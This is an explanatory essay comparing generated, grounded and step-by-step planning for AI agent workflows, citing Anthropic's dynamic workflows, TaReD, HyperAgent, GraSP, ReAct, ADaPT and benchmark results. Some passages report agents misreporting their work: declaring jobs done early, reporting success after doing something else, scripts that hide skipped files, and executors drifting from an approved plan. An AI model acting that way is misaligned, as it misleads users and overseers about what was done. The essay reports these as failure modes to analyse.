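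In a trial described in *Dynamic Workflows*, the developer Sizikov (2026) had Copilot convert an old set of instructions for customer-support agents into a program. The program translates a customer's message into English, has an agent judge its mood, then calls one of three agents depending on whether the mood is positive, negative or neutral. Users can cap the number of subagents and the running time, and can roughly cap the credits a run spends. A run that reaches a cap stops and keeps its results, so the user can raise the cap and resume.

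Sizikov likes that the feature pins down the coordination in code and lets a team share it, which is nearly the argument for fixed graphs. GitHub recommends the feature for processes that people run often, and says the same steps run each time. Claude Code likewise lets users save a script as a command. A graph can therefore be generated for its first use and fixed by its second. But saving a graph doesn't test it, and Geambasu and colleagues wanted the testing at least as much as the reuse.

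### Why generate the graph at all

The first reason is that requests are open-ended. On Shen and colleagues' map of 23 Hugging Face operations, each operation has about ten possible successors, so there are very roughly 20,000 four-step chains whose types fit. No team would write a workflow for each. Real requests surely cluster on a small share of these chains, as advocates of a workflow store expect, but few teams would have a workflow for the request about the boy's pose and the girl with the book.

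A more general workflow would cover more requests, but Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), by Thariq Shihipar and Sid Bidasaria, argues that a workflow that has to handle every edge case usually ends up generic. A model that writes the program for one request can leave out whatever that request doesn't need and add steps no general workflow would include, such as having three reviewers read a business plan, one as an investor, one as a customer and one as a competitor.

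The second reason is that a generated graph needs no author for each case, and no maintainer afterwards. Hand-written programs around a model contain assumptions about what the model can't do by itself, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) warns that these go stale as models improve. Suppose a developer once cut long documents into ten pieces because the model of the day lost track of anything longer. A year later the cutting may only do harm, and somebody has to notice and remove it. When the model writes a new graph for each request, the graphs can improve along with the model. (This only helps if the model has a realistic idea of its own limits.)

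The third reason is scale. Shihipar and Bidasaria describe three ways a single agent goes wrong on a long job. It may declare the job done too early, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It tends to favour its own findings when asked to check them. It also gradually loses track of the original goal, because Claude Code has to summarise a long conversation to make room, and the summary can omit a detail such as "don't change X". Separate subagents with short, narrow jobs avoid much of this.

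The largest example in Anthropic's announcement is Bun, a program for running JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used dynamic workflows to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. One workflow worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory, which Rust requires programmers to settle. The next translated every file, with hundreds of subagents working in parallel and two reviewers on each file. A loop then fixed errors until the build and tests ran clean. Anthropic reports that eleven days after the first change, the translation had about 750,000 lines of Rust and passed 99.8% of the existing tests. The new version was not yet in production at the time of the announcement.

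Translating a program is close to an ideal job for this method. The work divides neatly along the old files, and the old tests show whether the new code behaves the same way. Few open-ended requests come with a ready-made way to divide the work or tests to check the result.

*Claude 管理智能体新增动态工作流* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test from October 2026 in which Anthropic hid 70 bugs in a codebase of 116,000 lines. A single agent found between 14 and 27 of them per run (at most 39%), while a dynamic workflow consistently found 66 (94%).

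The cause is less clear. The workflow presumably used far more computation, and 杨 gives neither the cost nor the number of false alarms. More importantly, the comparison is between many agents and one. A developer could have written a fixed program that starts one subagent for each part of the code and another to check each finding, and it might have found just as many bugs. The three weaknesses of a long conversation are likewise good reasons to split up the work, whether a developer or the model writes the program that splits it.

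The model writes a program that suits the job within minutes, for somebody who would never have written one. Shihipar and Bidasaria list patterns for these programs, and several of them, such as routing, resemble those in Anthropic's 2024 guide. The model chooses among the patterns, combines them and decides how many subagents each needs.

The main drawback is the extra computation. Anthropic says dynamic workflows may use significantly more tokens, and that most ordinary coding tasks don't need a panel of five reviewers.

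### Keeping the operations out of the planner's view

A planner could see every operation in the pool before it writes anything. There are two arguments for showing it much less.

One limit is the length of the prompt. Wu and colleagues' largest pool has 260 operations. If each description takes 150 tokens, the planner must read 39,000 tokens for every request, most of them about operations it won't use. *HuggingGPT* avoids this by giving the planner only the types of task and adding descriptions of individual models later, a few at a time. Current models can read far longer prompts than ChatGPT could in 2023, so this limit matters less than it did, but longer prompts still cost more.

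The other argument is that a plan can be reused across systems if it doesn't name specific models. "Detect the pose, draw a new picture in that pose, caption it, read the caption aloud" makes sense whichever models are available, but a plan that names a particular pose detector breaks if the developer withdraws that detector. HuggingGPT can use a new model once someone adds its description, with no change to the planner's prompt.

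Dynamic workflows go further, since a script can describe the work in plain words and let each subagent find its own tools. The instruction to look for missing login checks would work for any competent coding agent. The code around it is less portable because Claude Code and Copilot have different functions for starting subagents, but a model could probably convert a script from one system to the other without much trouble.

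HuggingGPT hides only part of its model pool from the planner, which sees the full list of task types and is told to use nothing else. A planner that sees no list has to guess what the system can do and is much more likely to invent steps.

### A plan can read well and still not run

This is the main objection to generated graphs, and the invented step "Transfer the pose" is an example of it.

People who favour generation can answer that almost any step counts as a real operation if a subagent runs it, because a subagent accepts any instruction in plain words. A Claude Code subagent told to transfer a pose, for example, could search the project for a suitable tool or try to write one. But the subagent may fail, or do something else and report success, and the mistake would show up later and less clearly than a call to an operation that doesn't exist.

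The runtime catches some faults. A script with a syntax error doesn't run, and a subagent asked for an answer in a fixed format gets five attempts before the call fails. These checks cover only form, so a script can pass them all and still be unworkable. Shihipar and Bidasaria suggest using agents to sort a long list, such as 1,000 support tickets by severity, with a separate agent for each comparison of two tickets. This works for finding the worst ticket, which takes 999 comparisons in a knockout tournament. Putting all 1,000 in order takes at least about 8,500 comparisons, so the script would hit the limit of 1,000 subagents long before it finished. They also suggest ranking the tickets in groups and merging the groups, which avoids the problem, but the model has to take the limit into account when it chooses a method.

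Before a run starts, Claude Code can show the user the planned phases and, on request, the full script. But in automatic mode it asks only before the first such run. With ultracode on, a setting that has Claude plan a workflow for every substantial task, it doesn't ask in automatic mode at all. Even when the user does see the phases, they can look sensible in a plan that doesn't work.

Another answer is to check the results. A script can start a second subagent to try to refute each finding of the first, and Claude Code's built-in research workflow drops claims that don't survive this. But this only tests the findings that were reported, so it can't catch missing ones. The last line of Anthropic's sample script for login checks discards the empty result left by any subagent that failed, so the returned list doesn't show that some files went unexamined. Sizikov's program handles a similar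 failure better. If the agent that judges the customer's mood returns nothing, the program treats the message as neutral and marks the run as degraded. An angry customer may still get a bland reply, but the failure is recorded.

The last answer is that a failed plan often does little harm. Anthropic advises trying a large job on one folder first. If the script is wrong, Claude can edit it and relaunch, and the new run reuses the results from before the first change. This works well for searches, audits and code in a separate copy of the project, where a bad plan wastes only time and tokens. It doesn't help with the hotel booking, where the first sign of a bad plan might be a charge for the wrong dates.

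Even where retrying takes little time or compute, a plan written as a script has to allow in advance for what its steps will find. Pydantic's *Dynamic Workflow*, the documentation for a similar feature in a Python toolkit, recommends such scripts when the coordination can run as code and the main model doesn't need to use its judgment after each step.

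## The case for generating the graph only from known operations

The planner that wrote "Transfer the pose" made a sensible plan, but the plan relied on an operation the system didn't have. Grounded planning tries to prevent this. It can make the prompt longer and the plan harder to move to another system, but the user wants a plan that this system can run.

### How much to tell the planner

A designer can tell the planner nothing about the operations, or give it their names, their descriptions, their input and output types, or the whole operation graph. Each addition lets the planner avoid another kind of mistake, but most of them lengthen the prompt.

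Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, tested Google's small Gemma 4 E4B model as a planner with a pool of 23 tools for monitoring and maintaining industrial equipment. The model scored 0.47 on a form of node F1 with full details of the tools in its prompt, and 0 without them. After training on about 1,700 examples of the tools and how to use them, it scored about 0.64 without the details, and leaving them out cut the prompt from about 2,400 tokens to 128. So a planner can learn the pool beforehand instead of reading about it every time, but it needs retraining whenever the pool changes.

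A list of operation names is enough to rule out invented steps if a program enforces it. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), the planner's output format allows only existing operations with their real parameter names, so the planner can't write an invented step such as "Transfer the pose". It can still refer to the result of a step that isn't in its plan. The program detects this error and makes the planner try again, up to eight times.

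Names help less in choosing between real operations. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, analysed 367,174 tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Of these, 169 were named send_email, and they had 78 different sets of parameters.

Descriptions of what each operation does should help a planner choose Pose-to-Image over Text-to-Image. Li and colleagues had five models choose between tools that differed in only one respect. The models tended to choose a tool more often when its description explained the parameters or the returned result. Changes to the input fields had a larger effect. When a task required sending a copy to a second recipient, and only one email tool had a field for that, all five models picked that tool even if it was listed second.

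Input and output types also rule out many impossible links, such as one from Pose Detection to Text-to-Image. Types are less useful in ordinary business software, where nearly everything is text or a number. For example, a place's name and its identifying code may both be text, but an operation that needs the code can't use the name.

For that reason Lee, Kim and Jo (2025), in *In-N-Out*, had two software developers work out which outputs actually fit which inputs. One of their maps covers the 457 operations of AppWorld, a simulation of nine consumer apps such as Gmail, Spotify and Venmo. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini a call with a missing input and had it pick the operation that could supply it. The model was right 57.3% of the time when a program shortlisted candidates by their descriptions, and 82.8% when the program used the map to put real suppliers first. Without the map, the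 model was right about 80% of the time when the supplier was in the same app and 6% when it was in another app.

The gains on whole tasks were smaller. Lee and colleagues used τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop and an airline. They added notes to each tool's documentation on which other tools could supply its inputs. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 60.9% to 62.6% for the shop and from 50% to 60% for the airline, or five more tasks out of 50. In one airline task, the agent needed a passenger's date of birth but filled in the flight date instead. With a note in the documentation that another tool returned the date of birth, the agent called that tool first.

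| What the planner gets | What it can prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing reliably | Any fault |
| Names | Invented steps, if a program enforces the list | The wrong choice between similar operations |
| Names and descriptions | Many wrong choices | Links between operations whose data don't fit |
| Input and output types as well | Links with no type in common | Links where the type fits and the content doesn't |
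| The whole operation graph | Links that aren't on the map, and forgotten suppliers | A possible route that does the wrong thing |

Even the whole map allows the plan that describes a stick figure aloud, if it has a link from Pose Detection to Image-to-Text. *ToolGraph as a Q-Function for Test-Time Scaling of Tool-Use Agents* (2026) recommends using such a map as a filter that takes little compute to narrow the possible calls, and leaving the decision to a component that also has access to their arguments. A designer can train the map into the planner instead of putting it in the prompt, as *GRAFT* (2026) does by giving each operation its own token.

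### TaReD: looking operations up while planning

Showing the planner every operation becomes awkward when there are hundreds. A common solution is to have a model pick the operations that look relevant and show the planner only those. If the model leaves out an operation that the task needs, the planner can't use it.

*TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent look up operations as it plans. It first arranges the pool of operations as a tree, with the whole pool at the root, increasingly specific categories on the branches and one operation at each leaf. Each category has a short card describing what its operations do, what information they take and return, and what they can't do. Each leaf holds the exact call details, such as parameter names, required values and possible errors.

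The tree for AppWorld has 137 categories and 457 leaves. OpenAI's coding agent Codex drew up the categories from the public documentation, without access to the test tasks or their solutions. An ordinary program then built the tree and checked that every operation appeared in it exactly once. Some operations, such as logging in, matter to several branches, so the tree also has cross-references between related categories.

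Mao and colleagues illustrate the method with a request to look up a project's deadline in an email and add it to Todoist, a to-do list app. The agent starts at the root, reads the cards there, and opens the branch for email. Only the cards it opens go into its prompt. If a branch doesn't have what the task needs, the agent can try another, so it can still reach every operation.

Once the agent has enough information, it decides whether it can carry out the request directly. If it can't, it splits the request into subtasks, here finding and reading the email and then creating the to-do item. Each subtask gets a goal, the branch where its operations probably are, and references to the earlier results it needs. For each subtask, the agent again looks in the tree and either carries the subtask out or splits it further. It finishes one subtask, including all its parts, before it starts the next.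 The plan can't contain a cycle, because a subtask can only depend on earlier ones. If a subtask fails, the agent goes back to the level above and can revise the remaining subtasks.

The agent reads an operation's exact call details only when a subtask is ready to run. In the example, it doesn't need to know Todoist's fields while it is still looking for the email. When it reaches the second subtask, it opens the leaf for creating a task, fills in the title, and takes the due date from the first subtask's stored result. That result has a reference, so the agent can fetch the deadline without copying the whole email into its prompt.

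### What the AppWorld test found

Mao and colleagues tested TaReD on the hardest tasks in AppWorld's challenge set, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna for every run. A program checked the state of the apps after each attempt. They compared TaReD with ReAct, which works in a step-by-step loop, with ADaPT, which splits a task only if it can't do the whole task directly, and with Plan-and-Solve, which writes a complete plan in plain words and then follows it. They also ran TaReD with three other ways of finding operations. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, each with several variants of the same job. The last column gives the share of scenarios in which a system completed every variant.

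| System | Operations the agent could find | Tasks completed | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-Solve | A preselected subset | 29.3% | 16% |
| ADaPT | A preselected subset | 46.7% | 22% |
| ReAct | A preselected subset | 51.3% | 26% |
| TaReD | A preselected subset | 51.3% | 32% |
| TaReD | All 457, from short descriptions | 52.0% | 22% |
| TaReD | A subset it could add to | 58.7% | 42% |
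| TaReD | The tree | 69.3% | 48% |

With a preselected subset, TaReD completed the same number of tasks as ReAct. Recursive splitting by itself therefore did not increase task completion, and the 18-point gain came from replacing the subset with the tree. ReAct was not tested with the tree, so a plain loop with the same tree might have done about as well.

Giving the agent the full set of descriptions was barely better than giving it the subset. Mao and colleagues think that so much text distracts the model. The percentages are consistent with 150 tasks in 50 scenarios. If so, the difference between 51.3% and 52.0% is one task, and the tree's lead over the expandable subset is 16 tasks.

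Mao and colleagues also found strong evidence that preselection had blocked 12% of the tasks by leaving out a necessary operation. These tasks made up 24.3% of the failures. Completing all of them would have raised the score from 51.3% to about 63%, still short of the tree's 69.3%. So the tree probably helped in other ways, perhaps by making it easier for the agent to split tasks in sensible places. With the tree, the agent came across only about 34 of the 457 operations on average and read the exact call details of about 11.

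### HyperAgent: working back from missing inputs

TaReD's tree groups operations by what they do, but it doesn't record which operation can supply another's input. *HyperAgent* (Zhai, Tan and colleagues, 2026) builds its planner on those links, starting from Lee and colleagues' map of AppWorld. It treats each operation as a single connection from all of its required inputs to all of its outputs, because a call can't run until every required input is available. Some operations, like logging in, return little and mainly change something, so *HyperAgent* also records effects, such as an open session, and links them to the operations that require them.

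Lee and colleagues give the example request "Follow all the EDM artists on Spotify that have at least 1K followers". The call that follows an artist needs the artist's ID and an access token. A search for operations with a similar meaning will find the one for following artists but may miss the one for logging in, because it has nothing to do with music. HyperAgent starts from the operations that match the request and works backwards. For each input, it adds the most promising operations that could supply it, then does the same for their inputs. In the tests, going back more than two steps brought in more irrelevant operations and hardly improved the results.

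A language model then receives this part of the map and writes a task graph of subtasks. For each link, it must identify which output of the earlier subtask provides which input of the later one. It also suggests a few operations that could complete each subtask, but does not specify the full set of calls.

When a subtask is ready to run, a program works out what is missing:

missing inputs = inputs the chosen operations need − values already available − outputs of the chosen operations

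If the agent has already logged in to Spotify, only the artist's ID is missing. The program adds operations that supply as many of the missing inputs as possible, adds any new inputs those operations need to the list of missing inputs, and repeats until the list is empty. The same subtask can therefore need a login in one run and not in another. If the program finds no complete set of calls, or if a call fails, the model revises the rest of the graph.

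Two tables in *HyperAgent* give conflicting results for GPT-4o on AppWorld's 168 normal and 417 challenge tasks. In one, HyperAgent completes 63.1% of the normal tasks and 35.7% of the challenge tasks. In the other, it completes 67.1% and 40.2%, and 63.1% and 35.7% are the results of a rival that plans first and then runs the ReAct loop. ReAct alone completes 48.8% and 30.2% in both tables, so HyperAgent leads it by 14 to 18 points on normal tasks and 5 to 10 on challenge tasks. Its lead over the rival planner could be about 17 points or only about 4. HyperAgent also led every rival with GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, though with Llama it completed only 8.9% of the challenge tasks.

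Zhai and colleagues report that HyperAgent used fewer calls and tokens than ReAct, which kept going back to the documentation and retrying. Performance also fell when they removed the map from the planning stage or replaced the backward search with a search by meaning. The experiments used 2024 models, so the scores can't be compared with TaReD's.

### GraSP: links with types, and local repair

Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GraSP*, work with skills, which are reusable procedures such as "heat an object in the microwave". Many agents search a library for relevant skills and put them in the prompt as a flat list. GraSP turns the list into a task graph before anything runs. A language model proposes which skills to use, and a program checks their arguments against the library and adds three types of link:

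- A state link means that one step makes true something that another step requires. An agent has to pick up an apple before it can heat it.
- A data link means that one step's output is another step's input.
- An order link records that one step usually comes before another, for example because it did so in earlier successful runs.

The program can drop an order link if the links form a cycle. It keeps state and data links unless there is proof that they no longer apply.

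The executor checks each step's requirements before the step and its result afterwards. It uses a success signal from the environment or compares recorded states, and relies on a model's judgment only if no check that takes less compute is available. If a check fails, the program tries to repair the part of the graph around the failed step. It can change the step's arguments, insert a step that provides what was missing, substitute another skill, change nearby links, or skip the step if its result is already in place. Steps that have passed their checks stay as they are. If local repair fails, GraSP replans the whole graph or falls back on ReAct. It also uses ReAct from the start if it has little confidence in the skills it found.

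Xia and colleagues ran eight language models on six test sets of household tasks, science experiments, online shopping and command-line work. GraSP had the highest average score in all 48 combinations of model and test set. With their main model, DeepSeek V3.2, it beat ReAct, which had the same skills as a flat list, by 3 to 6 points on five of the sets. On the command-line set, the difference was half a point and not statistically significant. Those tasks are mostly single commands, so they have few dependencies to get wrong.

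On the household tasks, GraSP cost 5% less per task than plain ReAct. ReAct with the flat skill list cost 58% more than plain ReAct because it resent all the skills with every call. The full GraSP system scored 80.6 on the same tasks, compared with 78.6 without local repair and 77.4 when it replanned the whole graph after each failure, which threw away finished work.

They also took 387 real cases from a system with over 10,000 daily users, mostly requests for data and some moderation of users' posts. The table gives each cause of failure as a share of all cases:

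| Cause of failure | ReAct with a flat list of skills | GraSP |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent steps in the wrong order | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| An intermediate result that nobody checked | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| A temporary error in a tool | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| The wrong skill | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| A request that couldn't be completed | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| All failures | 26.1% | 13.1% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from better ordering and checking. GraSP chose the wrong skill almost as often as the flat list did, because a graph of skills can't correct a bad search of the library. TaReD's tree is aimed at that search, so the two methods might work well together, but neither group tested this.

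### The price of finding and describing operations

Looking up operations takes extra model calls. Mao and colleagues admit that moving down several levels of a tree can be slower than choosing a subset once. They store cards that the agent has already read, which avoids repeated lookups but makes the prompt longer. They gave every system 600 seconds per task, so TaReD's score already reflects any tasks it was too slow to finish.

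*Efficient On-Device Agents via Adaptive Context Management* (2025) uses a simpler method, showing names and short descriptions while the planner chooses and full call details afterwards. But TaReD's 52.0% run worked much like this and did no better than preselection.

Some models also handle lookups badly. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models the same actions through different but equivalent sets of tools. Most of the open models failed when the tools split one action into several dependent calls, such as one to look up an operation's details and another to use it. The two closed models had more trouble when shown a large catalogue at once, so a tree probably suits strong models best.

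An agent may find a useful operation and still not use it. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on shopping tasks with 1,665 tools, which the agents could find only by searching. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 77.06% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 51.90%. In failed runs, 78.0% of the calls that didn't help came after the agent had already found a tool that would have helped.

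Somebody also has to describe the operations. AppWorld has 1,916,351 possible pairs of an output and an input. Automatic filters reduced these to 48,757, and Lee and colleagues had two developers each judge all the remaining pairs. At half a minute per pair, that would take each developer about 400 hours.

Language models can identify some of these links. GPT-4.1 classified links in a balanced AppWorld sample correctly only 47.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. A smaller model, trained on the developers' answers for a different set of operations, reached 66.3%. Its map raised the share of correct suppliers from 57.3% to 73.0%, about three-fifths of the gain from the developers' own map. Running the calls to see which outputs work as inputs is more direct, but *GOAT* (2025) calls doing so for every pair prohibitively expensive and uses cheaper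 filters first.

The number of possible pairs of tools grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. *ParaAgent* (2026) maps 50,011 tools. Even after a program shortlisted the likely pairs, language models made 3,366,913 judgments to find 147,503 links, and 16,991 tools had no links.

TaReD and GraSP need less preparation. Codex wrote TaReD's categories, and GraSP uses only the description that a developer has to write for a skill anyway. But these descriptions are often poor. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of MCP tools, found repeated tool names in 73% of cases, and thousands of tools whose descriptions explained parameters incorrectly or omitted what the tool returns.

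Small wording details also affect which tool a planner chooses. When Li and colleagues renamed the recipient field of an email tool from "to" to "recipient_id", the models chose that tool over an otherwise identical one only 1% to 10% of the time. A request usually gives an email address, and "recipient_id" suggests some other kind of identifier.

### When the catalogue lacks an operation

A plan made only from known operations can't do anything the catalogue leaves out. If the pool for the pose request had no Pose-to-Image and the output format admitted only listed names, the planner would probably write Text-to-Image, and the user would get a picture in the wrong pose. Without the restriction, it might have written "Transfer the pose", and the executor would have stopped with an error. Restricting the names can therefore turn an obvious fault into a hidden one, unless the planner may also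 answer that no operation fits. TaReD's agent can stop and report that the available operations aren't enough.

A designer can also include an operation that covers the gaps, such as one that writes and runs code, though this has the same weakness as a subagent that accepts any instruction. Alternatively, the designer can let the model add operations to the pool. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) trains a model to build and use tools. When the model practises using tools during training, it sees only a tool's description and not its code, so a badly described tool is hard to use even if it works. A new tool also has no record of working, so adding it improves coverage but reduces the reliability that a catalogue is supposed to provide.

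A catalogue can also be out of date. In one version of their test, Liu, Lin and colleagues replaced some of the tools on the routes to an answer with broken or misleading ones, but always left at least one route that worked. When only the longest route remained, GPT-5.4 completed 11.36% of the tasks. Agents coped worst with tools that returned a useless value, such as "tuna" for the status of a refund, instead of an error, and often passed such values to later calls.

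## The case for planning as the work proceeds

Even when every operation in a plan exists and the order is sensible, the plan can fail because of what one operation returns. A planner that writes the whole task graph at the start has to guess every result, whereas an agent that plans as it works can see each result before deciding what to do next.

Suppose the planner gives the correct plan for the pose request, and Pose Detection and Pose-to-Image run without errors. The new picture shows the girl in the boy's pose, with both hands out in front of her, but the book is missing. Image-to-Text captions it "a girl carrying a tray". An executor that follows the complete plan sends this caption to Text-to-Speech, and the user hears an accurate description of the wrong picture. An agent that chooses one step at a time reads the caption before choosing the next step. It can notice the missing book,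 run Pose-to-Image again with the words "a girl reading a large open book", and caption the new picture.

If Image-to-Text is out of service, the executor draws the picture and then stops with an error. The step-by-step agent can switch to Visual Question Answering and ask what the picture shows.

A planner could write branches for such surprises in advance, as the developer of the interview program did. But if each of the four steps can end normally or in three unexpected ways, there are 4^4 = 256 possible paths, and the plan still has no branch for a surprise the planner didn't think of.

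### ReAct: choose, observe, choose again

ReAct is the best-known step-by-step method. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had a model write a thought in plain words, choose an action, read the result, and repeat until the task was done. Before it chooses action number t, the model reads the context

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where each a is an action and each o is an observation, meaning what came back from the environment. The thoughts go into the context too, but they change nothing outside it. There is no separate task graph. If the model has a plan, it is somewhere in the thoughts, and the next thought can change it.

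The original results are now mainly of historical interest, since Yao and colleagues used Google's PaLM, a 2022 model. On ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as putting a clean mug on a desk, their best ReAct prompt completed 71% of the games, and the best prompt without thoughts completed 45%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, ReAct bought the right product 40% of the time, compared with 30% without thoughts.

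ReAct did slightly worse than plain reasoning on questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages (27.4% correct against 29.4%). In a sample of wrong answers that Yao and colleagues read, invented facts accounted for 56% of plain reasoning's failures and none of ReAct's, because ReAct looked things up. But faulty reasoning accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for plain reasoning. A common fault was that the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

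The thoughts may not have caused the gains. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success on tasks like ALFWorld to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the test tasks. Trivial changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, affected the results.

### ADaPT: split a step only when it fails

A ReAct agent has to keep track of its whole plan while it makes each small decision. *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) lets the agent write a plan only when it needs one.

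The agent first tries the whole task in a ReAct loop. If it reports failure, a planner splits the task into subtasks, usually three to five, and the agent tries each in the same way. The planner can split a failed subtask again, up to a set depth. It joins subtasks with AND if all must succeed and with OR if one is enough.

An agent might be asked to put a clean mug on a desk. If it fails when it tries the whole task at once, the planner might split the task into finding a mug, cleaning it and putting it on the desk. If the agent then finds a mug right away, that step needs no further planning. If it doesn't, the planner can split the search into two alternatives, looking on the countertop or looking in the cabinet. A detailed plan written at the start would have had to guess where the mug was.

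Prasad and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI's later models have long since overtaken. TextCraft is a game in which the ingredients of a recipe may have recipes of their own. The table gives the share of tasks each method completed:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 43.3% | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| A complete plan, then execution | 43.3% | 17.0% | 27.0% |
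| ADaPT | 71.6% | 44.0% | 52.0% |

The complete plan beat ReAct on TextCraft, where the recipes determine most of the steps, but did much worse than ReAct on WebShop, where the agent can't know which products a search will bring up. ADaPT also adjusted to task difficulty. On TextCraft, it split tasks into an average of 1.9 levels for recipes two levels deep and 2.8 for recipes three levels deep.

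ADaPT relies on the agent to detect its own failures. If the agent accepts the caption about the tray, it reports success and ADaPT never calls the planner. Prasad and colleagues found that the model's judgments of its own success closely matched the real outcomes in their games, where the feedback is clear, but warned that this may not hold elsewhere.

### Replanning

An agent can also write a complete plan and then revise the remaining steps as results come in. In the pose request, it would keep the boy's pose, which is still usable, and replace everything after it with a new Pose-to-Image step, a new caption and the speech.

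Designers have to decide what triggers a revision. If the agent replans only after an error, it will read out the caption about the tray, because no operation returned an error. If it reconsiders the plan after every step, it has more chances to notice the problem, but it makes about as many model calls as ReAct. GraSP's checks after each step are a compromise, since a program can do many of them without a model.

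*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common hybrid, in which the agent writes a high-level plan and works through each step with a ReAct loop. It recommends ReAct alone for unfamiliar environments, where each result determines the next step, and planning first for well-defined tasks that have known tools and include parts that can run in parallel.

The hybrid also has a weakness. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out that nothing forces an ordinary ReAct executor to follow the plan it receives, so the agent can drift from the plan without revising it. The written graph then no longer describes the work, and a user who approved the plan has approved something the agent isn't doing.

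### Complete plans and next steps on the same benchmark

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, tested twelve models on 4,209 cases from 22 areas, in five settings:

- Complete planning (1,109 cases): the model writes the whole plan before anything runs.
- Step-by-step planning (900 cases): the model gets the work so far, with its results, and predicts the next one, two or three actions.
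- Irrelevant tools (1,500 cases): the list also contains 2 to 10 tools that look suitable and are no use.
- Broken tools (300 cases): an important tool returns an error, and a substitute is available.
- Unsolvable tasks (400 cases): the right answer is to refuse.

The tasks came from existing benchmarks and a public agent platform, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was used to make many of them harder. The extended tasks averaged 12.3 steps. The main tests did not run the models' plans. Another model judged whether each plan would work, and could accept one that differed from the reference.

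The judge also looked for six types of error. The table shows how often each occurred, as a share of cases:

| Error | GPT-5, complete plan | GPT-5, next steps | Claude Sonnet 4.5, complete plan | Claude Sonnet 4.5, next steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the goal | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Stopping early or leaving out part of the task | 2.9% | 0.8% | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| Breaking an instruction or constraint | 16.4% | 5.9% | 24.4% | 3.9% |
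| Faulty logic, such as a wrong order or a missing prerequisite | 6.3% | 16.3% | 11.4% | 16.2% |
| Misusing a tool | 2.3% | 8.2% | 3.2% | 7.0% |
| Inventing facts or results | 3.8% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 1.7% |

Complete plans broke far more constraints than single next steps did, perhaps because a constraint such as a budget applies to the whole task and one action has few chances to break it. The next steps contained more faulty logic and more misused tools.

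Overall, the models did better at next steps. The "shared" columns come from a fairer comparison in which Sun and colleagues used the same 300 underlying tasks for both, and asked only for the single next action:

| Model | Complete plan correct | Next steps correct | Complete plan correct (shared tasks) | Next action correct (shared tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 77.4% | 80.0% | 87.3% |
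| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 80.1% | 81.0% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 77.3% | 72.3% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 69.2% | 58.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 57.6% | 27.7% | 73.7% |
| Average of all 12 models | 34.9% | 62.1% | 42.3% | 76.1% |

On the shared tasks, every model was better at the next action, by 33.9 points on average (95% confidence interval 23.1 to 44.7). The gap was small for the strongest models but very large for the weak ones.

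The benchmark supports the claim that models choose actions much better when they can see what has happened so far, but it doesn't show that step-by-step agents finish more tasks. A complete plan has to get every step right, while the step-by-step score covers one action, chosen after a history that Sun and colleagues had already checked. An agent that got each action right 87.3% of the time and could never recover from a mistake would finish only about 20% of twelve-step tasks. Real agents do recover from some mistakes, so whether they finish more tasks depends on how often they recover.

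Language models also choose actions less accurately the further ahead they have to plan. GPT-5 got the next action right in 87.3% of cases, the next two in 77.7%, and the next three in 67.3%.

When the tool list included irrelevant tools, GPT-5's accuracy on complete plans fell by 22.0 points, from 77.3% to 55.4%, while its accuracy on next steps fell by 6.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 12.3 points on complete plans and 0.9 on next steps. Sun and colleagues conclude that step-by-step planning resists this kind of noise better, but a complete plan gives the model many chances to pick a wrong tool. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 0.9 points at each of twelve steps, it would lose about 10 points in total, close to the 12.3 its complete plans lost. If GPT-5 lost 6.7 points at each step, it would fail more than half of its tasks unless it noticed and corrected its mistakes.

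When a tool broke, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to the substitute 76% to 78% of the time. GPT-4o did so 42.3% of the time and more often used another tool for a different action. Gemini 2.5 Flash called the broken tool again 24.3% of the time.

For the unsolvable tasks, Sun and colleagues changed 100 tasks in four ways. This was a test of complete planning, so the model had to spot the problem before doing any work. These are the refusal rates:

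| Why the task was impossible | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory instructions | 80% | 65% | 72% |
| Missing information | 40% | 43% | 19% |
| A necessary tool removed | 75% | 65% | 16% |
| A necessary image or video missing | 89% | 16% | 53% |

When a necessary tool was missing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to refuse 84 times out of 100. A step-by-step agent would at least reach the point where it needed the tool, though it might then use a bad substitute.

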